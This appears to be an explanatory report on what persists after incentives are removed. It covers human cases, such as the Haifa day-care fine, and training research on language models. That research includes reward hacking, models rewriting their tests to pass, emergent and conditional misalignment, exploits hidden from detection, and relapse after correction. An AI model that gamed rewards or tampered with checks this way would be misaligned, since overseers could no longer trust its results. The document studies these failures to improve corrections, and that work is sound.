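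If the renewed hitting earns nothing and fades, it is a transition harm caused by withdrawing the replacement incentive. It also shows that the first adaptation had persisted even while it caused no damage. Such persistence is more of a concern with habits than with calculated gaming. For example, a Hanoi rat farmer who had switched to a paid job and then lost it would have had little reason to breed rats again while their tails were still worthless.

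### The day-care fine

Parents at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, had to collect their children by 4 p.m. When some came late, a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. That was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres posted a notice cancelling the fine, without giving a reason.

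The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Last four weeks of the fine (weeks 13–16) | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine made parents arrive later, and ending it did not make them punctual again. Ending it did no measurable harm, however, because parents were about as late afterwards as in the last weeks of the fine. The extra lateness was a lasting harm from the fine itself, and it would presumably have continued if the centres had kept the fine. The records stop four weeks after the cancellation, and parents may have become more punctual after that.

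One of several explanations Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract did not say what would happen if they came late, and they may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. In the formal version, a strict owner can expel a child while a mild owner can only charge a fine, and parents don't know which kind they are dealing with. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild. Parents who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels then come as late as they like, and cancelling the fine does not make them fear expulsion again.

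Another explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and parents went on using the service when the price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini admit that this account needs an extra assumption, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain the final weeks. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

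Lateness might also sustain itself. A teacher already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so parents have less reason to hurry when others are late. If the fine led enough parents to arrive late, they could have kept doing so after it was removed, without any lasting change in their morals or their opinion of the owner.

The evidence that fines increase lateness is mixed. Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and emphasised the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. If the information explanation is right,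 the threat of exclusion may have mattered most, because parents could not assume that a fine was the worst that could happen.

There was no comparison group in Asnières, and Deschamps and Pénin studied the fine while it was in force, so their results don't show what happens when a fine is removed. In an online survey based on the Haifa case, respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would return to their old habits when it ended. But their answers about an imaginary day-care centre may not match how they would behave at a real one.

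### Donations after a matching offer

*Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* (Meier, 2007) tested what happens to donations after matching ends. Each semester, students at the University of Zurich could give 7 Swiss francs to a fund that made cheap loans to fellow students and 5 francs to one that supported foreign students. For one semester, the university told 600 randomly selected students that an anonymous donor would add 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both. Meier compared the 532 who stayed enrolled with 10,847 students who received no offer.

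While the offer lasted, the share of students giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points among those who received it and fell by 2.7 points among the others. Some of the students who started giving to both funds had previously given to only one. A semester later, many of them seem to have stopped giving altogether instead of returning to one. The share of students who gave nothing was then 4.1 points higher in the group that had received the offer than among the others, compared with about one point higher before.

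Meier checked whether students gave less after the matching offer ended because they had donated early. He looked at students who had always given the full 12 francs. The offer could not have increased their donations, yet in the semester after it ended they gave an average of 10.6 francs, against 11.1 for similar students who had never received it. The drop was also larger after the smaller matching offer than after the larger one, which would be odd if students were subtracting the donor's contribution from their own.

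The offer may instead have made giving feel less voluntary, or suggested that few other students gave. It may also have led students to expect matching and to look for a charity that provided it. Meier's experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

The total damage was small. Over the three semesters after the offer, the average donation was 0.35 francs lower in the group that had received it. But it had already been 0.17 francs lower before the experiment, so the offer accounts for at most about half the gap, or roughly 2 per cent of a typical donation, which could be due to chance. When Meier analysed the semesters separately, only the first showed a statistically significant fall. The loss looks like a transition harm, though with decisions made only twice a year, it took much longer to fade than a rat's reaction to weaker sugar water. Meier also cites two earlier studies of other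 charitable causes that found no fall in the share of people giving after temporary incentives ended.

### Do ended rewards damage motivation?

Many psychologists believe that paying people for something they enjoy can make them enjoy it less. If so, ending the payment could leave them doing less of it than if nobody had ever paid them. This may have happened with English doctors' screening for problem drinking.

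In a typical experiment, researchers pay some people to draw or solve puzzles, stop paying them, and then compare how much they continue in their free time with how much an unpaid group does. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 101 such studies and found that the people who had been paid did less. The decline came from money and other tangible rewards that people had to earn. Unexpected rewards had no such effect, and praise increased later motivation, at least among college students. Oleg Urminsky, a marketing professor who later challenged their interpretation, describes these results in Chicago Booth's *The Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make*.

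The review was part of a long argument. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce concluded that the negative effects of rewards were limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron and colleagues replied with a new analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, and found that rewards are not harmful in general and can increase motivation for dull tasks.

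Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, analysed 142 randomised laboratory experiments and largely agreed with Deci and his colleagues. After tangible rewards ended, people who had received them did 0.39 standard deviations less of the task than unrewarded people. Standard deviation is a measure of how much people vary. If the results follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of unrewarded people did more than the average rewarded person. The difference was largest, at 0.48, when people had to complete a task to be paid, and smaller, at 0.24, when the payment depended on how well they did it.

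People who had been paid did not generally report finding the task less interesting. This weakens the claim that payment had reduced their enjoyment, though people may not judge their own motives well. In 42 groups of workers, Lehtivuori found no overall link between rewards and how much people enjoyed their work.

Most of the laboratory experiments also don't show how long the drop lasts, because the researchers measured behaviour only just after the reward ended. Goswami (2016) followed people for longer in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, the thesis behind a 2017 article with Urminsky. Online workers chose 30 times between a short maths problem and a funny or interesting advertisement, each lasting 30 seconds. Nobody earned extra for the first eight choices. For the next ten, half the workers could earn 5 cents for each problem they solved. Nobody earned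 extra for the last 12 choices, and the workers knew this in advance.

In the first of these experiments, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88 per cent of the time while the bonus was available, against 61 per cent in the unpaid group. On the first choice after the bonus ended, 53 per cent of the paid group chose maths, against 72 per cent of the unpaid group. But over all 12 final choices the groups were almost level, at 66 and 65 per cent. When the paid period is included, the bonus clearly increased the amount of maths people did.

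Goswami then pooled ten experiments with 1,098 people and found the same dip. It had effectively disappeared by the third unpaid choice, about a minute after the payments ended. Later, the people who had been paid chose slightly more maths than those who had not, and said they found it more interesting.

Goswami and Urminsky think the dip occurred because people wanted a rest after working harder than usual. A short, easy break removed it. The dip also disappeared when the bonus was 50 cents instead of 5, although the theory that payment undermines enjoyment predicts that larger payments do more damage. People Goswami had paid to watch videos did not avoid videos afterwards.

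Two later experiments in *The differential effects of reward prospect and reward reception* (2024) found a similar effect in a quick-response task where rewards were available on only some attempts. People who knew in advance whether they could earn a reward were slower on unrewarded attempts right after earning one. People who learned about a reward only after responding did not slow down in this way.

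These results explain how earlier experiments could have found a real drop but no lasting damage. But Goswami's final round lasted only about six minutes. The workers were also all paid to take part, so their interest in maths may never have been much like a child's interest in drawing. They knew that the bonus was temporary, while a worker who loses a long-standing bonus may have come to rely on it.

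Field studies provide better evidence about longer periods. Goswami reviewed 18 in which people received temporary rewards for behaviors such as studying, exercising or giving up smoking. According to Chicago Booth, none found that people ended up worse off than those who received no reward. Urminsky also describes an experiment in which the economist Roland Fryer paid children in Dallas $2 for each book they read. Their reading comprehension improved, and about half of that gain remained after the payments stopped, though by then it was too small to distinguish from chance.

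Goswami's review left out studies of children and studies of charitable giving and other activities meant to benefit others. It therefore offers little reassurance about cases like the Zurich donations, or about any payment for work that people used to do out of duty.

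## Training experiments on what a model keeps after its reward is corrected

A model that has learned a habit from a faulty reward keeps it until further training changes it. Training under a corrected reward weakens the habit only if answers that show it now score worse than answers that don't. Removing the bonus that taught the habit often makes the two kinds of answer score the same.

### Removing a bonus and penalising a habit

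Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

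Suppose a model writes four correct answers to a question, and each earns a reward of 1. Two of them show a pointless habit, such as mentioning goblins, as some of OpenAI's models did. The table shows what happens if the developer gives extra reward for the habit, ignores it or penalises it.

| Treatment of the habit | Rewards of the two answers with it | Rewards of the two without it | Advantages with it | Advantages without it |
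|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | +1 | −1 |
| No bonus | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | −1 | +1 |

The bonus makes the habit more common. Removing the bonus stops that growth but does not reverse it, because every advantage is then zero and training on the question no longer changes the model. If half the model's answers contained the habit when the bonus ended, about half still will. A penalty makes the habit less common.

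Shrinking the bonus may not help much either. In this group, a bonus of 0.01 produces almost the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with the bonus. The smaller bonus has less effect in a group that also contains wrong answers, because most of the variation then comes from the difference between right and wrong.

A penalty doesn't work if all four answers contain the habit, because all four lose 0.5 and the advantages are zero again. The developer then has to show the model answers without the habit before the penalty can work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising only the exploits a developer can detect may also shift a model to exploits the developer can't detect.

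Groups with equal rewards are common in practice. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows that as a model becomes more accurate, most groups become almost entirely correct and most advantages shrink towards zero. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, equal-reward groups tended to become more frequent during training. According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the usual charts of loss and accuracy look stable while this happens. A developer could therefore run corrective training for a long time without seeing a problem, even though the training barely changes the habit.

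Some developers also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier copy. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only this penalty changes the model. It reduces the habit if the copy dates from before the bonus. If the developer makes the copy when the correction begins, it has the habit too, and the penalty helps to preserve it. Other developers omit this penalty, as in the training recipe of *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025).

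The habit may not be permanent. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so training on other questions can accidentally make the habit more or less common.

### Habits that accompany success

A model usually gets some answers wrong, and a habit can then spread or shrink without any reward of its own. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this. Let s be 1 for an answer that has the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the share of answers with the habit is

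Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. It is positive if answers with the habit gain more probability than the rest. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers contain the habit, and 80 per cent of those are correct, compared with 60 per cent of the others. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.03 and of each wrong answer by 0.93, which raises the habit's share from 50 to 50.5 per cent. If both kinds of answer were equally accurate, the share would stay at 50, and if the accuracies were swapped, it would fall to 49.5. These small changes can add up over the many steps of a training run.

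Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct, but the share of suggestions that were correct varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. The researchers then tested the models with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, and the formula closely tracked the change.

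No one had rewarded these models for agreeing with anyone. A developer who removes a reward for agreeing with users could therefore still teach agreement by accident if users are usually right in the remaining training questions. To avoid this, the developer would also need to include plenty of questions in which the user is wrong.

### Rewards that are safe to remove in theory

A developer can remove one kind of extra reward without changing which behaviour is best. Developers often add rewards for progress towards a goal, because a robot that earns nothing until it finishes a long task may never discover how to finish it. This is called reward shaping, and it easily goes wrong. If a household robot earns a point whenever it carries a mug closer to the sink and loses nothing for carrying it away, it can collect points indefinitely by walking back and forth.

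Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal.

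Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 near the sink and 0 both far from it and at the sink itself, where the task ends. Carrying the mug from far to near earns 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. The robot loses 10 on the next step, whether it goes on to the sink or turns back. Because that loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 9, and the total is zero. The robot gets an early reward for approaching the sink, but it gains nothing by walking back and forth.

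The same cancellation happens on longer routes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the sum. After T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and s_T is the state the robot has reached. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as T grows. The second is the same for every policy that begins in the same place, so it cannot change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change to it may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

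For the guarantee to hold in a task that ends, the final state should have a potential of zero. Otherwise, the robot may earn extra for finishing in one place instead of another. The potentials can change during training, but each step must then use the old potential for the state the robot leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. A developer who simply stops the shaping reward in the middle of a task breaks this rule. A robot near the sink has already received its 9 and would keep it, whereas the formula would subtract 10 on the next step. Withdrawing the reward between tasks avoids the problem.

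The bonus for goblins is not potential-based, because a potential-based scheme would give every complete answer to the same question the same total bonus, and this one rewards only answers with the habit. While the bonus lasts, those are the only optimal answers. Once it ends, all four answers are equally good, so the corrected reward provides no reason to prefer the plain ones.

### Why the learned policy may still differ

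The theorem concerns the best possible policies, and training may stop well short of them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies a simple learner that keeps a table of how much future reward it expects from each action. The paper shows that a learner given a potential-based shaping reward makes exactly the same updates as one that receives no shaping reward but starts with its estimates raised by Φ(s). The shaping reward's influence therefore disappears if learning runs to completion, but a learner that stops early may still show it.

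A bad starting point can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also warns that a poor choice of potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from the useful parts of a task. If the developer removes the shaping reward while this is happening, the model may never have tried the behaviour that the true reward favours.

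When several policies are optimal, the theorem preserves all of them but doesn't determine which one a model will learn, so an old reward can leave a model with one harmless habit instead of another. Bahrpeyma also cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's exact equivalence holds for neural networks, where a change made for one situation also affects others. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a large language model keeps after a correction.

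### Misbehaviour that survives in familiar contexts

Some of the best evidence comes from models that learned from bad examples instead of a bad reward. When researchers fine-tune a language model to write code with hidden security flaws, it may also begin to give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

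Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether good examples could repair such a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each from three separately trained models.

After 10,000 good examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The researchers then added an instruction to write each answer as a text string in Python, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code training. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt resembles the earlier bad training.

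Even after the tenfold rise, the rate was only 0.41 per cent, or about one answer in 240. If the researchers scored all 2,400 answers, roughly ten were bad, compared with about one without the coding instruction. In the model whose results they show question by question, the bad answers came from only two of the eight questions. By comparison, in the original study of the effect, GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

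Correcting the model was therefore far better than leaving it as it was. The corrected model still gave misaligned answers at a very low rate, while a model that had never seen the insecure code gave none to the same prompts. This residual harm could still matter for a model that answers millions of coding questions, but the rate can't be used to estimate the number of bad answers, because most of those questions would look nothing like the eight in the test.

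The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some conditional misalignment remained even after about 43,000 good examples.

Much more of the misalignment remained when the model was trained on good and bad examples together. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture containing 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent of the prompts with the coding instruction, but to less than 0.4 per cent of the ordinary ones. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

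Insecure code made up more than a third of the repaired model's fine-tuning examples, yet the rate with the coding instruction was only 0.41 per cent. Correcting a model afterwards seems to have worked much better than diluting the bad examples, perhaps because the good ones came last. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not design the two experiments to test the order of training.

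Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's behaviour in general and also ties bad behaviour to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template or a mention of fish. Good examples of ordinary conversation correct the general shift but contain few of those features, so they do less to break the association. If that is right, a developer should include prompts that resemble the bad training data in both the correction and the tests, but one who doesn't know what that data looked like may have no practical way to guess which prompts to try.

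### Does this apply to rewards?

Dubiński and colleagues trained models to copy examples rather than to earn rewards, but they describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and others that used reinforcement learning. In that experiment, models learned to game their rewards and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training with chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained when the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. That figure is the share of misalignment that survived in the worst case, not how often the models misbehaved.

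There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning leaves weaker associations than copying does. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers that it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for false answers, and compared the result with fine-tuning on another model's false answers. When they asked the eight open-ended questions under the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from the other model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited similarly from learning from its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

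### How long a correction lasts

Developers often continue training a model after correcting it, and companies that download an open model may fine-tune it again for their own purposes. This further training could bring back a habit that seems to have gone. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the corrected behavior returned.

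The experiments used models that had deliberately been given one of two kinds of bad behaviour. Some models cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, such as a note that a senior researcher had endorsed option E. The hint always pointed to a wrong answer, and without it the models answered normally. Other models had been trained on insecure code and misbehaved on many different prompts. Most experiments were run on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and some on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

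For the cheating models, the researchers measured an exploit rate. They took the questions a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often adding one made it switch to the planted wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 26.1 per cent before it was taught to cheat and 70.3 per cent afterwards.

They then tried to correct it with 1,000 questions that contained misleading hints. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model copied examples of sound reasoning that ended in the right answer, cut the exploit rate to 5.9 per cent. GRPO, with a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one, cut it to 6.6 per cent. The researchers' own method, PEARL, cut it to 2.0 per cent.

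Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, all its answers to a question may be correct and earn equal rewards, so GRPO has nothing to compare. PEARL addresses this by taking answers in which the model had cheated, cutting them off partway through, and having the model continue from there. Some continuations recover and others go on to cheat, so their rewards differ and the model can learn from them.

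The difference between 5.9 and 2.0 per cent was consistent over three training runs, but it amounts to only four or five questions in each test, because the models answered about 115 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint. All three methods also left the model much less easily misled than it had been before it learned to cheat. It is unusual for a corrected model to do better than one that never had the flaw, but besides withdrawing a reward, this correction taught the model to resist exactly the kind of hint that the test used.

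The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate after each correction and again after further training. The unrelated examples were general reasoning problems, and the cheating examples were of the kind from which the model had originally learned the habit.

| Method of correction | Straight after correction | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
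|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Further training on unrelated material roughly doubled the exploit rate, whichever correction method the researchers had used. The rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1 per cent, so most of the correction survived. Training on 500 examples of cheating raised the rate only slightly more, but training on 2,000 reversed much of the correction, even with PEARL.

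On the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL, although it removed slightly less of the cheating at first. It cut the exploit rate from 71.9 to 3.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for PEARL. After training on 2,000 examples of cheating, the model corrected by ordinary fine-tuning cheated less than the one corrected by PEARL. Its exploit rate also rose less after the unrelated training, from 3.9 to 4.5 per cent, while PEARL's rose from 1.6 to 4.0. He and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning held up well here because its examples could target the hints directly.

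GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate stayed at 74.8 per cent, and accuracy without hints fell from 46.8 to 25.1 per cent. When a short round of ordinary fine-tuning came first, the exploit rate fell to 1.3 per cent, because the model then produced some honest answers for GRPO to reward. Its accuracy without hints was still only 40.8 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent before it learned to cheat. Training the model from the failed run on the 6,000 unrelated examples also lowered its exploit rate, to 5.2 per cent, although none of those examples was meant to stop it cheating.

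### Relearning insecure code

The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time. It had no single trigger for the researchers to target, so they corrected it with 500 examples of good answers to general questions about safety and ethics. They then fine-tuned it on insecure code again and compared it with an original GPT-OSS-20B trained on the same code for the first time.

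| Model | Before the insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never corrected | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by fine-tuning, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by fine-tuning, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The corrected models relapsed more slowly than the original model had learned the behaviour. If the correction had only suppressed the behaviour, one might expect them to relapse faster. However, the corrected models had also received safety training that the original had not. To find out whether the earlier exposure left any weakness, the researchers would have needed to give the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code.

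PEARL's advantage is smaller against a stronger version of GRPO. PEARL generates up to three times as many answers per question, so He and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same number of answers as PEARL, this time without the preliminary fine-tuning. After 18,000 examples of insecure code, that model's misalignment rate was 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for a matching version of PEARL. Standard reinforcement learning with more computing power therefore achieved most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

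Unrelated training did not bring this broader misbehaviour back. After training on 6,000 reasoning examples, the rate in a model corrected by ordinary fine-tuning fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent, and the rates in models corrected by the other methods hardly changed. But these figures come from open-ended questions like those Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models passed. Such a test could miss conditional misalignment when the prompt has no coding instruction.

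### Starting again from clean weights

A developer who doubts that a correction has worked can return to a checkpoint from before the flawed reward and train the model again. This avoids the old adaptation but requires repeating all the useful training since then. The new model may still learn to game the repaired reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this by training new policies from scratch on rewards that researchers had repaired. The repairs generally worked for the new policies, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, the new policy performed worse when it was trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

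## Training experiments on what happens when an exploit is closed

A developer who discovers an exploit usually tries to close it by repairing the tests, penalising the behaviour or changing the rules. In experiments, some models then returned to honest work, some switched to another exploit, and some kept the old one in a form that a developer wouldn't notice.

A new or hidden exploit does not prove that the correction did harm, because the outcome has to be compared with leaving the flaw in place, as with the cobra bounty. If a model games 26 per cent of its tasks after a correction but would otherwise have gamed most of them, the correction was incomplete but useful. Several of these experiments also applied the correction from the first step of reinforcement learning, before the model had adapted much, so they are better evidence about preventing gaming than about stopping it once a model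 has learned it.

### When honest work pays too little

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The researchers deliberately introduced a weakness by giving the models permission to change the tests, without prompting them to use it. They note that a developer could simply remove this permission.

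For about the first ten training steps, the models often tampered with the tests, but most attempts failed and earned little reward. The models then shifted towards solving the problems. They rarely succeeded, and after about 25 steps they returned to tampering with a different method, which worked and dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this pattern in five separate runs. Wu and Tang do not report an extinction burst, which would have been a surge in tampering when it earned little reward.

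The exploit stayed open throughout this experiment. It stopped being rewarding because the models were bad at it, and became rewarding again once they improved. Training responds only to rewards, so a botched exploit has much the same effect as a blocked one. The results therefore suggest what can happen when gaming no longer earns reward and honest work does not yet earn it.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, makes this situation unstable. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, and all of them compile but fail the tests. Each earns 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. If one of the eight instead earns 3.5 through successful tampering, its advantage is 2.65. If four of the others had solved the problem honestly, its advantage would have been only 0.77, the same as that of each honest solution. A rare exploit therefore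 influences training much more when no answer solves the problem honestly.

Wu and Tang tested this explanation by giving the models easy and medium problems instead. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did return to it. They also limited the number of correct answers that could influence each training step to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. This second test is more convincing because it varied how much the models could learn from honest solutions without making the problems harder.

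The models could tamper with the tests throughout, so the rebound was not a harm caused by withdrawing an incentive. Locking the tests would have stopped this exploit, but the models would still have learned little from problems they could hardly ever solve. Easier problems gave Phi-4-mini another way to earn the reward, and so served as a replacement incentive.

### Penalties that let honest work recover

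*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful correction. The models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but could also earn the reward by tampering with the files that defined and checked the puzzle. The researchers separately calculated whether each answer was correct and kept that result out of ordinary training, so they could measure both gaming and honest performance exactly.

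Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned the exploit by themselves. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them without being asked to. Qwen2.5-7B still had a gaming rate of almost zero after this fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 96 per cent.

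Khalifa and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty for exploits. An honest success still earned 1 and a failure 0, but an exploit earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the run. Every penalty brought gaming below 20 per cent, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model's honest performance recovered and continued to improve.

The penalties worked even though an exploit still earned more than a failure. The table shows how GRPO would treat a single exploit in two invented groups of four answers.

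| The other three answers | Exploit's advantage if it earns 0.75 | Exploit's advantage if it earns 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One honest success and two failures | +0.70 | −0.15 |
| Three failures | +1.73 | +1.73 |

A large penalty makes the exploit less likely in future if the group includes an honest success to compare it with. When every honest attempt fails, the exploit is still the best answer in the group even after the large penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between the penalties. A penalty that leaves the exploit with some reward therefore works only if the model can do the honest work at least some of the time. This fits Wu and Tang's results.

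Other corrections suppressed gaming but damaged honest performance. In one run, the researchers included a strict warning against changing the tests in every prompt, and the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero. With a milder warning, the share settled at about 40 per cent. The strict warning was clearly worse than a penalty, but less clearly worse than doing nothing, because a model that cheats 96 per cent of the time also solves very few puzzles honestly.

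Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the flawed reward still left the exploit open. The model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than under any other condition. This method requires the developer to check every example for correctness once, whereas the penalty requires a way to detect tampering in every answer during training.

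The penalty also reduced gaming on programming tasks the model had not been trained on. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 38 per cent of the unpenalised model's apparently successful answers were exploits, and increasing the penalty reduced this to 15 per cent. The rate before training was 3 per cent, so the penalty reversed most of the rise.

These penalties kept a slight tendency to cheat from growing. Khalifa and colleagues did not test introducing a penalty once Qwen2.5-7B was already cheating 96 per cent of the time. GRPO might fail to remove a habit that strong, as it did when used alone on He and colleagues' cheating version of Qwen3-4B.

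### Closing loopholes one at a time

A correction can fail even when it blocks every exploit discovered so far. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in 72 simulated rule systems, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 on real regulations, leaving out later amendments that closed known loopholes. They invented another 20, then made the last 20 by rewriting those as fictional worlds.

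Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3-30B, to read a set of rules and write plans for scoring as highly as possible under them. A second model predicted each plan's outcome and scored it. After each round, the researchers added a rule banning every loophole that had worked and continued training under the longer list. Any later plan that broke a ban earned nothing.

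In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the trained model found loopholes matching 61 per cent of the omitted amendments. Its original training data may have described some of these loopholes. In the simulated rules on drug patents, for example, the first loopholes it found matched ones that Congress addressed in 2003 and the Supreme Court addressed in 2013. In the invented and fictional systems, it found about 52 per cent of the planted loopholes, and some methods that searched for plans without changing the model's weights did as well or better.

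Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the systems based on real regulations. The list of loopholes kept growing until the end, but most of the highest scores came early. Later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones while appearing to comply with the new rules. The researchers explain that many bans covered the visible form of a loophole but left its cause intact. Some of the apparently new exploits were therefore earlier ones in a different form.

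Multiplying the penalties in the score by up to 20 delayed the model's first successful loophole but hardly reduced the number it found. In three high-stakes systems, the most effective of several changes to the training method only cut the share of known loopholes found from 70 to 57 per cent.

The design encouraged this persistence by giving a valid plan an extra half point if it beat the best score from earlier rounds, which favoured further searching over settling for an ordinary lawful plan. The scores also came from another language model's account of what would happen, not from real institutions.

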